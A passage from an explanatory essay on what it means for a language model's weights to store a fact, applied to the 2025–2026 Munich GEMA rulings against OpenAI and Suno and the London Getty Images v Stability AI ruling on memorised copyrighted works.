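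The problem with the first premise is that description length measures how much one could learn from the weights, not which state in them produced an answer. One network might have memorized 100 digits of pi, while another calculates them. Against a baseline that can compute pi, both save about 0 bits, yet they work differently, and the first would probably fail if asked for the 101st digit. Similarly, a text file that contains "2 + 2 = 4" stores that sentence even though nobody would learn anything new from it.

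The four tests therefore apply to a way of answering and not to an item:

| How the network answers | Persistence | Separability | Causal dependence | Origin of the detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recites a phone number it learned | Yes | Depends on the network | Yes | The trace |
| States a nationality it learned | Yes | Depends on the network | Yes | The trace |
| Guesses a nationality from a surname | No | No | No | The cue and general knowledge |
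| Recites digits of pi it learned | Yes | Depends on the network | Yes | The trace |
| Calculates digits of pi | No | No | No | A formula |

Some answers fall between these rows. Suppose a network would give "Swedish" a probability of 80% from the woman's surname alone, and 28% from a weak trace of her biography alone. If the two are independent evidence, together they raise the probability to 99%. The near-certainty depends on both, and no natural threshold determines whether the network retrieved the answer or reconstructed it.

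### What "stored fact" can mean

Four positions are available on the distinction, and each gives "stored fact" a different meaning.

| Position | The weights store a fact if... |
|---|---|
| The distinction is sharp | they contain a lasting state for that fact, which someone could remove without affecting other facts |
| It is graded | they carry some information about the fact beyond general knowledge |
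| It is relative to a reader | a specified reader can get the fact from them without supplying it |
| There is no distinction | they dispose the network to state the fact when suitably prompted |

The sharp position suits a few networks, such as the one-layer transformer in which each subject had its own row of attributes. For a large language model, it has the odd implication that the model doesn't store a phone number if the number shares its weights with other facts so thoroughly that nobody could remove it without affecting them, even if the model learned the whole number from one source and recites it correctly.

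The graded position can count the first four digits of a phone number as partial storage. But it needs separate measures for separability and the origin of the detail, rather than a single scale from retrieval to reconstruction. The letter in the compressed archive is only partly separable, but all its detail comes from the archive. Much of the blurred portrait's detail comes from elsewhere, even though the portrait is fully separable.

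A reader-relative account makes sense of facts that a network can recall in only one direction. In the small matrix memory, the link from "German" back to Merkel is stored for an engineer who can use the matrix in reverse, but not for the network. Budding makes the related point that some rules in neural networks may be hidden only in the sense that people need special tools to find them, while others might have no meaningful description even in principle.

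On the dispositional reading, in the last row of the table, a network stores whatever its weights dispose it to say. This reading is simple to test but too broad, because it implies that a program that computes pi stores every digit it could ever print. Budding uses a network that tells cats from dogs to explain why one might want more than dispositions. The network's answers could fit a rule about pointed and floppy ears or one about the shape of the pupils equally well, so the answers alone don't show which rule guides it.

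Budding instead adopts the philosopher Martin Davies's idea of tacit knowledge. A system has tacit knowledge of a rule if it has an internal structure that corresponds to the rule and helps to cause its behaviour, even though the rule is not written out anywhere in the system. Behaviour that merely matches the rule is not enough. Davies thought that neural networks could not meet his conditions. Budding argues that transformers can, and regards the evidence from editing facts in these models as convincing but preliminary.

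Her account doesn't require separate weights for each fact, so it fits the graded and reader-relative positions best. Those two positions are compatible, because one can ask how much of a fact a given reader can get from the weights, as long as one states the baseline. None of the three arguments requires giving up the distinction altogether.

### Two courts on copies in a model

Judges have had to decide a version of this question under copyright law, which gives authors control over copies of their works. In November 2025, courts in Munich and London reached different results on whether a model's weights contain such copies.

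GEMA, a German society that manages music rights, sued OpenAI over nine song lyrics, including Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken". The Munich Regional Court (LG München I) found for GEMA on most points and gave its reasons in *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025). Both sides agreed that the lyrics had been in the training data. With web search off, GEMA's lawyers had asked the chatbot simple questions, such as what a given song's lyrics were, and received recognisable, though altered, versions. The court held that the lyrics were too long and complex for the resemblance to be chance.

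OpenAI argued that users can provoke such outputs, and demonstrated this with a 13-part riddle. It asked the chatbot for another word for "without breath", for 6 times 6 as a number, and so on, then told it to join the answers. The chatbot produced two lines each from the songs "Atemlos" and "36 Grad". The court replied that GEMA's questions had not steered the model in this way. This is in effect the test of origin. The riddle's cues supplied nearly every word of the lines, while GEMA's questions supplied little more than the title.

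Under German law, a reproduction is any physical fixation of a work that lets people perceive it, directly or with technical help. LG München I held that a model meets this definition if it can generate likely sequences of tokens that recognisably reproduce the lyrics. The court did not require a separate data record to be identified in the weights, and it left open how memorisation works in detail. It compared the model to an MP3 file, which discards part of a recording, and to a progressive JPEG, which scatters the information about a picture across the file.

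These comparisons show that a copy can be incomplete or scattered. They don't address shared storage, because an MP3 file normally stores one recording, while a model uses the same set of weights to produce all its outputs. A compressed archive whose files share a dictionary would have been a closer comparison and would have supported the same conclusion.

In London, the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about the training, which had not taken place in the United Kingdom. It argued instead that the model was an "infringing copy" that people in the country had imported by downloading it. The judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that an intangible thing such as a downloaded model can be an infringing copy. But she held that it must have contained a copy of a protected work at some point, even briefly, and that Stable Diffusion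 never had.

| | Munich | London |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4 and GPT-4o | Stable Diffusion |
| Works | Nine song lyrics | Photographs and other images |
| Legal question | Does the model contain reproductions of the lyrics? | Is the model an infringing copy if its making involved copying? |
| Evidence that the model had memorised the works | Recognisable lyrics in reply to simple questions | None, and Getty did not claim that it had |
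| Decision | Yes | No |

The two courts therefore disagreed less than their results suggest. Getty argued that the weights didn't need to contain its pictures, because developers had copied the pictures to train the model. Smith rejected that argument, and since Getty hadn't claimed that the weights did contain its pictures, she did not have to decide whether a model that could reproduce a particular photograph would contain a copy of it. Her reasoning seems to allow for that possibility, since the expert witnesses agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce nearly identical versions of some training images.

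One expert also pointed out that a set of images used in training took up about 220 terabytes, while the weights of an early version took up 3.44 gigabytes. The weights are about 64,000 times smaller, so they cannot hold all the images. This comparison, like any argument from total capacity, does not show whether the weights hold a few of the images.

Of the four tests, the Munich court relied on persistence, causal dependence and the origin of the detail, and expressly did not require separability. It took the reader to be an ordinary user asking a simple question, although it added that a work can be hard to extract and still count as reproduced. If the court had required a separate record for each text, it would have had to adopt the sharp position, and GEMA would probably have lost.

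Both rulings went to appeal. Smith gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025, explaining in the High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025) that the case depended on a pure question of law that no court had considered before and about which reasonable lawyers could disagree. Getty was due to argue its case before the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. The OpenAI ruling was still under appeal in August 2026, as Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) reports.

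By then the Munich court had decided a similar case against Suno, which makes a music generator. The court again found that a model had memorised works, in this case six pieces of music, but the judgment was not yet final. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250 000 euro penalty* reports that the court ordered Suno to stop storing the pieces in the model "as parameters or other data structures".

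Separability matters for complying with an order like this. A court can find that a model contains a song without identifying the weights responsible, but a company that wants to remove the song and keep the model has to change those weights without ruining the rest of the model. If it can't, it has to withdraw the model or retrain it without the song.
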